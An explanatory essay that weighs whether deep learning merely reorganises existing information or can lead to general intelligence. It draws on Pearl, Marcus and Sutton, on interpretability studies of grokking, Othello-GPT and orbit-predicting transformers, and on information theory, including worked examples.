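# Does deep learning only reorganise existing information, or can it lead to general intelligence?

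## The two views and the argument between them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and game-playing programs. Practitioners build a neural network, a large mathematical function arranged in layers, and adjust its numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers largely agree on how this works but disagree about where it leads, above all about whether it can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no settled definition, but it usually means something like a person's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems of any kind.

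According to the reorganisation view, deep learning mainly optimises, compresses and recombines information already in its data, so it is not a route to general intelligence. According to the scaling view, more computation, data and training of the same general kind produces qualitatively new abilities and may lead to general intelligence. It is hard to see where the two views conflict without knowing what training does.

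### Training a deep network

A network consists of units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes that stand for words. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer produces the output numbers. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes what the network learns as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The image network that set off the present boom in 2012 had 60 million parameters, and its builders trained it on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

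Training needs a loss function, which measures the gap between the actual output and the desired one as a single number, called the loss. A smaller loss is better. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new examples.

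One training step can be worked out by hand. Suppose a network has one input x, one parameter w and the output w × x, and its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient of (2w − 6)² is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The gradient is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, which gives an output of 3.6 and a loss of 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

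Even this toy network raises the question that divides the two camps. Given an input of 10, which was not in its training data, the trained network outputs 30. It is not obvious whether that 30 was "in the data". The 3 came from the example, but the rule "add 4" fits the same example equally well and would give 14. The designer ruled out "add 4" by choosing the form w × x.

Language models go through the same loop on a much larger scale, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, which is about 2.30 if that probability was 0.1 and 1.61 if it was 0.2. Engineers often convert the average loss into "perplexity" (10 and 5 in these two cases), which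 is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI recently published how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing development. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score on the results, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who rate answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a game ends in a win. At this stage, much of the training material comes from the model's own attempts.

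In ordinary use, the network's parameters stay fixed. The network turns the user's text into probabilities for the next piece of text, and a program draws one piece, appends it and repeats the process. Products for longer tasks also run the model inside a conventional program, called a harness, that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and controls what information the model receives.

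### The reorganisation view

The most quoted statement of this view comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). The toy network was fitting a curve when it found a line that passes through the data. Pearl objected that a fitted curve captures only associations. It can be used to link smoking with cancer, but not to work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes (an intervention), or what would have happened to a particular person who had acted differently (a counterfactual). He calls these three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, the ladder of causation. In the same interview he said that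 he was "very impressed", since nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

Pearl (2018) went further in writing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, he said that learning systems that work without a model of their environment "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI", and he supported this with a proof about what can be determined from observational data.

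After the release of ChatGPT, Pearl told his co-author in an interview that he had needed to reconsider the proof. He had not allowed for training data that consist of text, which can already contain causal knowledge that people worked out (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which either of two riflemen would kill the prisoner. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired. Pearl still denied that the program had a causal model of its own. He predicted, without offering a test, that it would have to start from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

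In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, Judea Pearl said that language models summarise models of the world that people have written down, and do not discover such models from raw data. For example, they receive doctors' interpretations of hospital records, whereas a scientist would start from the records themselves. He does not expect more data and computing power to change this. This criticism is closer to the reorganisation view than his description of deep learning as "curve fitting".

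Marcus reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his 2018 paper, he accepts that deep learning is a good way to optimise a complex system to represent a mapping, given enough data, but argues that it has trouble when new cases differ from old ones. He distinguishes interpolation between known examples from extrapolation beyond them. To illustrate the difference, he describes a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled other even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. The last binary digit had been zero in every training example, and the networks kept it at zero. Marcus did not propose to abandon deep learning, but he concluded that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" if the field is to reach AGI.

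Some of the paper has dated badly. Marcus wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, which any current chatbot can answer. His main claim has survived in altered form. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic methods, meaning traditional explicit rules and programs, and that the leading companies have quietly begun to add them. One piece of evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose source code the company published by mistake in March 2026. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of this code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But this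 figure counts lines of code, which are a poor guide to where the competence comes from. The same article notes that the expert knowledge comes from the model, while the surrounding code manages permissions, tools and memory.

Marcus faced a harder case in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the formal statement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "Truly,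 genuinely amazing" but adds that an exceptional mathematician had steered the work for months and that AGI has not arrived. His objection is now about how much guidance the system needed, and it does not depend on whether the proof merely rearranges existing mathematics.

The fullest recent statement of this view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science* by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. The paper argues that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as tools that let people use information other people have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number, and a language model does something comparable to the written record, which users can then have "reorganized, transformed, and restructured".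 On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Farrell and colleagues contrast this with intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and devise new goals. They write that language models are fundamentally different and that "scaling" will not change that. They support the claim about scaling mostly with conceptual arguments. They point to hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that models produce, as a sign that the systems have no conception of truth. They also say that nothing in principle prevents a future artificial system from having the missing capacities, since human brains have them.

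Two of the four have since restated the position. Shalizi (2025) called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe them as "no more than coarse-grainings" of their training texts, or simplified summaries that keep the main patterns and drop most of the detail. They add that the models are also no less than that, and that it is astonishing to have a working, searchable abstraction of whole bodies of culture.

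### The scaling view

The usual reference on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He recounts that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in what people knew about the subject. Each time this helped for a while, until a simpler method that could use more computing power overtook it. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of specialists who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

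Sutton's essay supports the scaling view with a historical pattern about which methods win, but the pattern does not show how far those methods will go. People often cite the essay as a prediction that larger language models would become generally intelligent, though it does not mention language models of the current kind. In its last paragraph, Sutton says he wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model that had only absorbed the written record would not be such an agent, so on this point he is closer to Pearl than the usual division into camps suggests.

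Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, states the view more directly. Infobae reports that on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he returned to a hypothesis he had formed in 2017, that cleverness and new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. Supporters also cite scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's loss and its size, data and computation.

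Even the pioneers of deep learning do not all agree on this. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 image network, as saying that an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025 has given way to a new age of research, "just with big computers". Both men doubt one recipe for using neural networks but have not turned against the networks themselves. When someone says "scaling is over", it therefore helps to check whether they mean language models, the present recipe or deep learning as a whole.

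### The argument in four premises

None of these critics sets out the reorganisation view as a formal argument. Assembled from their remarks, it runs as follows.

1. Training is the optimisation of a fixed objective over existing data.
2. Such a process adds no information.
3. So whatever a trained model does is a rearrangement of what people have already recorded.
4. General intelligence needs more than rearrangement.

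Conclusion: deep learning is not a route to general intelligence.

Premise 1 fits pretraining closely, since the objective never changes and the text exists before training begins. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model generates new attempts and learns from their scores. Pearl partly conceded this point when he told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions and so stands at "level one and three-fourths" of his ladder. Premise 2 depends on the meaning of "information". A theorem supports it in Claude Shannon's technical sense of the word, but that sense may not capture what people gain when they work something out.

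Much of the confusion comes from the word "rearrangement" in premise 3. In a narrow sense, a model rearranges when it stitches together recorded passages or stays close to them, much as Marcus's networks stayed close to the even numbers. In a wide sense, anything a computation derives from the records counts as rearrangement, so a mathematical proof rearranges axioms and a winning move rearranges the rules of chess. The argument is valid only if premises 3 and 4 use the word in the same sense. In the narrow sense, premise 4 is plausible, and premise 3 becomes a factual claim about models that experiments could refute. In the wide sense, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, at least for pretraining, but premise 4 looks doubtful because much of human thinking also derives ideas from what people already know.

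The slogan that deep learning "only reorganises information" has a similar ambiguity. On a weak reading, it describes the method, in which developers adjust parameters until the outputs fit the data. Sutton and Amodei could accept that without changing their position. On a strong reading, it sets a limit on what the resulting system can do, which is how Pearl meant his 2018 sentence about strong AI. The weak reading does not imply the strong one. "Adjust w until the error disappears" fully explains how the toy network came to store the number 3, but not how far the rule "multiply by 3" will hold. A critic therefore needs a further argument for the limit. Pearl offers his proof and Marcus points to the failures outside the training range, and either argument may be right or wrong for a given kind of model.

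One can also accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4. Someone might believe that models only work out the consequences of what people have written, yet think that general intelligence consists largely in doing this well, by noticing which known facts bear on a new problem and following them further than anyone has before. The program that beat Kasparov is a small precedent, since every legal move it could consider followed from rules that people already knew. Farrell and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that large models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

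A defender of premise 4 would answer that the rules of chess define in advance what counts as a move and a win, whereas a general intelligence has to gather new evidence and decide what to aim for. The strength of that answer depends on the definition of intelligence. François Chollet, for instance, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which does not obviously require the system to choose its own goals.

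The conclusion could be true even if the four-premise argument fails. Marcus's case rests on extrapolation and would hold even if premise 2 were false. "Not a route" can mean that deep learning will not reach general intelligence by itself or, much more strongly, that it is a dead end. Pearl holds only the weaker claim. When Harris asked him in January 2026 whether the approach was a dead end, he said no, "it's a step".

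## What optimisation produces inside a network

Training optimises a fixed objective over existing data (premise 1), but it does not follow that the trained network can only be a fitted curve, as critics often conclude. That conclusion confuses the training procedure with the program it finds, which is the calculation the network carries out on a new input.

The two hardly differ in the toy network with one weight, because it can only multiply its input by a constant. A large network can carry out a huge variety of calculations, depending on its parameters, and gradient descent searches among them. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a stored list of answers, a rough rule of thumb and an exact method can all have the same loss on the training examples and still behave very differently on other inputs.

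Defenders of deep learning often compare it with biological evolution. Natural selection keeps variants only because they leave more descendants. Yet it produced eyes, immune systems and brains that can do mathematics, although proving theorems has probably rarely affected how many descendants anyone left. Selection on one criterion can therefore produce structures with uses far beyond that criterion.

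The comparison with evolution shows only that optimisation can produce intelligence, and the two processes differ in several ways. Organisms live among competitors that change in response to them, whereas a text stays the same however well a model predicts it. Genes build a brain that acquires knowledge over a lifetime, but training stores knowledge directly in parameters that then stay fixed in use. Deep learning has the advantage that gradient descent calculates which way to move each parameter, while evolution depends on chance variation. The most serious difference for the scaling view is that people wrote the training text. A language model may therefore lower its loss by reproducing the products of intelligence, which evolution did not have available to copy.

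Analogies cannot show which kind of program training finds. In small networks, researchers can look.

### A network that learned to add

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. With a limit of 12, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on tables of such operations. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 7 is closer to 8 than to 50. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

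In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all of its training half correctly within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to catch up. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". Anyone who had stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have found a network that had memorised its examples, and could have cited it as clear evidence that deep learning only reorganises existing information.

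The network never generalised on the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the researchers' budget of training steps, even when they trained it on 95% of the entries. They also found that longer training could partly make up for missing data. When the network saw 25–30% of a table of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

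In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to 0 on reaching 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon fitted these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it did the calculation.

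The network places each number on a circle. For some whole number k, it turns the number a into the angle θa, where θ = k × 360°/113, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. To add two numbers, it adds their angles. A full turn brings the total back to the start, which takes care of the limit. The network obtains the total angle from two identities of school trigonometry:

cos(θa + θb) = cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb)

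sin(θa + θb) = sin(θa) cos(θb) + cos(θa) sin(θb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score, again by an identity:

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θ(a + b)) cos(θc) + sin(θ(a + b)) sin(θc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For example, with a limit of 5 and k = 1, θ is 72°. The numbers 3 and 4 are then represented by the angles 216° and 288°, whose cosines are −0.809 and 0.309 and whose sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum of the angles. These values correspond to 144°, or 2 × 72°, so the answer is 2. The score for c = 2 is 1, while the candidates 1 and 3 score 0.309, and 0 and 4 score −0.809.

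With 113 possible answers, a single value of k would separate them poorly, because the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct one. The network adds the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Besides finding the patterns, Nanda and colleagues tested the network's output. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply, and when they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. That fall would be hard to explain if the network worked in some other way.

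The measurements also showed that the apparently sudden insight had developed before it became visible. The network memorised its sums in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric method then formed gradually up to about pass 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums hardly moved. Performance on those sums jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded out. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both solutions fitted the training sums, but the trigonometric one needed smaller weights. As with "multiply by 3" and "add 4" in the toy network, the data alone did not determine which solution the network learned. The networks Nanda and colleagues trained never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure, although the million-step run by Power and colleagues had no weight decay.

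A training method that only fits data can therefore produce a network that does more than fit data. The objective rewarded correct answers to about 3,800 sums, and training produced an exact method for all 12,769. The result is modest, though, because every number in the test had already appeared in other training sums. The network was filling gaps in a finite table and, unlike Marcus's networks, did not have to handle numbers absent from its training data.

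Later studies have found similar methods. Networks that performed modular multiplication had puzzled researchers because they seemed to use a dense jumble of frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the jumble came from the analysts' mathematical tool, and the networks turn multiplication into addition. When only remainders after division by 7 count, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding the trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned addition from pictures.

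Other work gives reason not to read too much into the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting straight lines. Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same sums when its settings change, according to earlier findings cited in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

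### A hidden game board

Unlike a self-contained arithmetic table, a text records a world that produced it. A list of moves in the board game Othello does the same on a small scale. Players take turns to place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as C5 or D6. They gave it no rules, no board and no indication of which squares were neighbours.

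After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained a new network without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate was 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games, but some of the boards were not new, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

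Li and colleagues then tested whether the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, encoded the state of the board. They used a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, to classify each square as empty, black or white. In the best layer it was wrong for 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for an untrained network. A probe might succeed even if the network doesn't use the information. They therefore altered the activations in mid-calculation until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and checked whether the predicted moves became legal ones for the altered board. They report that they could control the network's output in this way.

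Linear probes, which only multiply and add, had failed on at least 20% of Othello squares. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the same network does represent the board linearly. A probe's results depend on whether its designer labels each disc as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

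However, a network can contain the board without making much use of it on new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on Othello games and then fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on a small new dataset. If a network organises its knowledge around the board, it should give the same answer in the new task for any two lists of moves that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at telling different positions apart.

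When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on Othello to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the right ones. They suggest that because pretraining had rewarded legal moves, the network kept as much of the board as legal moves required. Pretraining did help considerably on some tasks. The pretrained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Othello-GPT did more than recombine recorded games, but it apparently learned an incomplete representation suited to predicting legal moves rather than a general model of Othello.

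### Orbits with and without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues took their main example from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the paths by a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. His law also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that predicted orbits would also learn Newton's law.

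Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. When the model predicted positions 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance.

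A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. The method had an advantage over the networks, because a planet's own mass does not affect its path in these simulations and so cannot be inferred from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test orbit. They also ran a version with two bodies of comparable mass, where both masses affect the motion, and that network did no better.

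They also tested three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with ten true force values per system, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times. But the test was small, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models are more than a year old.

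*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and a network without reliable distances cannot arrive at a law that depends on distance.

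Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simpler orbits, entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding a little noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. In the network that could use 100 positions, probes of the activations still recovered the dimensions of the ellipse better (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the Newtonian force (about 0.9). When they restricted the network to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

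The network with the longer history also predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points tolerates noise. Kepler's solution therefore suited the training objective, which was accurate prediction. Newton's solution appeared only when the researchers withheld the longer history, which they did because they already knew that Newton's equations need just two positions. Their simulations also used the same sun throughout, so the force depended on distance alone, which is easier than the original problem. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

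The orbit experiments are the critics' best evidence in this section. An ordinary transformer with ample data fitted curves, much as Pearl said, and needed outside help to do more. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. This is consistent with Marcus's view that deep learning needs supplementing. However, the limit lay in the set-up and the objective. Liu and colleagues still trained their Newtonian network by gradient descent, on a loss that measured only errors in position.

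### Does optimisation imply forgetting?

Ibias (2025) argues in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* that premise 1 alone rules out general intelligence. He claims to prove that any method that adjusts weights to reduce a loss must suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of old skills when a network learns something new, which researchers first described in 1989. He concludes that the field needs a different approach.

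Ibias's proof depends on a definition and an assumption. He defines forgetting as any change in a method's outputs on an old set of examples after it trains on a new set. This includes lost skills, but also tiny changes in output and corrections of old mistakes. In the proof of his first theorem, he assumes that two solutions with different weights, each for a different problem, must give different outputs on every possible input.

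A network with two inputs, two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is a counterexample to this. Suppose that in the old problem the second input is always zero and the correct answer is 3x₁. Training sets w₁ to 3. In the new problem the first input is always zero and the correct answer is 5x₂. Because x₁ is zero, the gradient for w₁ is also zero, so training changes only w₂, to 5. The network's answers to the old problem stay the same, even though the problems differ and the weights have changed.

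Real networks rarely divide their work so neatly, and forgetting does happen when tasks share weights. The example refutes only the claim that it must happen. Ibias also offers a theorem that such methods inevitably do worse on new examples of a similar problem. That is hard to reconcile with the modular addition network, whose loss was close to zero on thousands of sums outside its training set.

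The argument applies even less to how developers train large models. Pretraining mixes all kinds of text, so the network never finishes one subject before it starts another. In Ibias's terms this is one problem, and another of his theorems rules out forgetting within a single problem. He infers that one huge network "will be unable to solve multiple, different tasks", but current chatbots translate, write programs and summarise documents with the same parameters.

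The forgetting Ibias describes does occur when developers train a finished model further. *ZeroFlow* (2025) notes that large pretrained models often forget because they overfit to a small fine-tuning dataset. How much a model forgets also depends on engineers' choices. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) found that plain gradient descent often caused less forgetting than Adam, a popular modern variant, and that choosing a different reasonable measure of forgetting could overturn a study's conclusions. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training. Ibias dismisses such remedies because they reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. People forget too, so it is not clear why general intelligence should require eliminating it.

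Ibias's alternative, Unsupervised Cognition, classified breast cancer cases with 95.32% accuracy and kept exactly that score after learning a second dataset on diabetes. But it stores a representation of every training example, and Ibias did not run a neural network on the same two datasets for comparison. The part of his argument that still holds is that a system has practical difficulty learning for years without its old data. Current models mostly avoid this difficulty because their parameters stay fixed in use, which also means they do not keep learning through their weights as a person keeps learning.

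### What the word "optimisation" settles

A network contains what it does because those contents lowered the loss, or because the training procedure happened to favour them among solutions that fitted equally well. We can therefore reasonably expect a network to lack things its objective did not reward. Othello-GPT's objective did not reward representing the complete board, and the orbit network's did not reward learning a force law. An objective as varied as predicting most of what people have written may reward learning much more, but it also leaves room for many shortcuts.

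Researchers can tell which of these a network contains only by examining it, and they have barely begun to do this for large models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, and they noted that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks. A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. Vafa and colleagues cite two analyses from 2024, one of a model trained on Othello and one of language models doing arithmetic, that found "bags of heuristics", or collections of rules of thumb, rather than a single method.

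"Curve fitting" may therefore accurately describe one network but not another, even when both were trained with the same procedure. A critic who applies the term to a particular model needs evidence from the model's weights or from its behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

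## Whether computation on existing data can yield new information

Premise 2 is that optimising a network over existing data adds no information. A theorem of information theory seems to prove this, and the theorem is correct and applies to training, but its measure of information differs from what most people mean when they say they have learned something.

### What the theorems rule out

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy, in bits, is

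H(X) = the sum over all x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the suit of a card drawn at random, with four equally likely values, has 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(W|X) is the average uncertainty about W that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W|X)

Suppose W is the suit of a hidden card and X is its colour. Learning the colour leaves two possible suits, so the uncertainty about W falls from 2 bits to 1, and the mutual information between W and X is 1 bit.

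The data processing inequality applies to a chain W → X → Y, in which someone works out Y from X without any further access to W. It states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Someone who knows only the card's colour has at most 1 bit of information about the suit, however they process that fact. This follows from adding up in two ways the information that X and Y together carry about W. One total is I(X;W) plus whatever Y adds for someone who already knows X, which is nothing, because Y came from X alone. The other is I(Y;W) plus whatever X adds for someone who already knows Y, which cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(X;W) is at least as large as I(Y;W).

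In pretraining, W is the world, X is the training text and Y is the trained network. Training also uses random numbers, but these are independent of the world and so add no information about it. The network therefore cannot hold more information about the world than the text does. In this sense premise 2 is true of pretraining, as it is of a scholar who stops making observations and only thinks about what is already in the library.

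Shannon's measure applies to sources of messages, not to individual messages. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that can send only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, however complicated those messages are. Kolmogorov complexity does apply to individual messages. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny complexity, whereas the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

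A similar limit holds here. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. One can join the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, with a few instructions to connect them, and the result outputs f(x). The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than that.

This law has an odd consequence for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information, although its weights take up megabytes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that the classical measures miss something important about learning.

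### Factoring 8051

The only prime factorisation of 8051 is 83 × 97. Since the product determines the factors, naming them to someone who knows the product adds zero bits in Shannon's sense. By Kolmogorov's measure they add almost no information, because a program of a few lines can find them by trying every possible divisor. Yet someone who needs the factors and cannot find them learns something when told "83 and 97".

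That person's gain comes from work. Dividing 8051 by each prime number in turn finds a factor on the 23rd attempt. Someone who notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can write it at once as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Both people start from the same number and reach the same answer, and neither theorem measures the difference in their effort. No publicly known method could factor a well-chosen number several hundred digits long on an ordinary computer in any practical time, and the RSA encryption system relies on this.

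The theorems leave out computational effort because of how they define their quantities. H(W|X) depends on the true probabilities of W given X, however long they take to calculate, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long it takes to run. Both describe an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would also learn nothing from a mathematical proof, since a theorem follows from its axioms. People and neural networks have limited computing power, so a measure of what they can learn has to take those limits into account.

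### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits into the definition. They start with a set V of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty about Y is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

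H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

With no input to go on, the same calculation gives H_V(Y|∅). Predictive V-information is the improvement that the input allows:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The definition of V-information also requires that the observer can always ignore the input, so extra input never makes the measure negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

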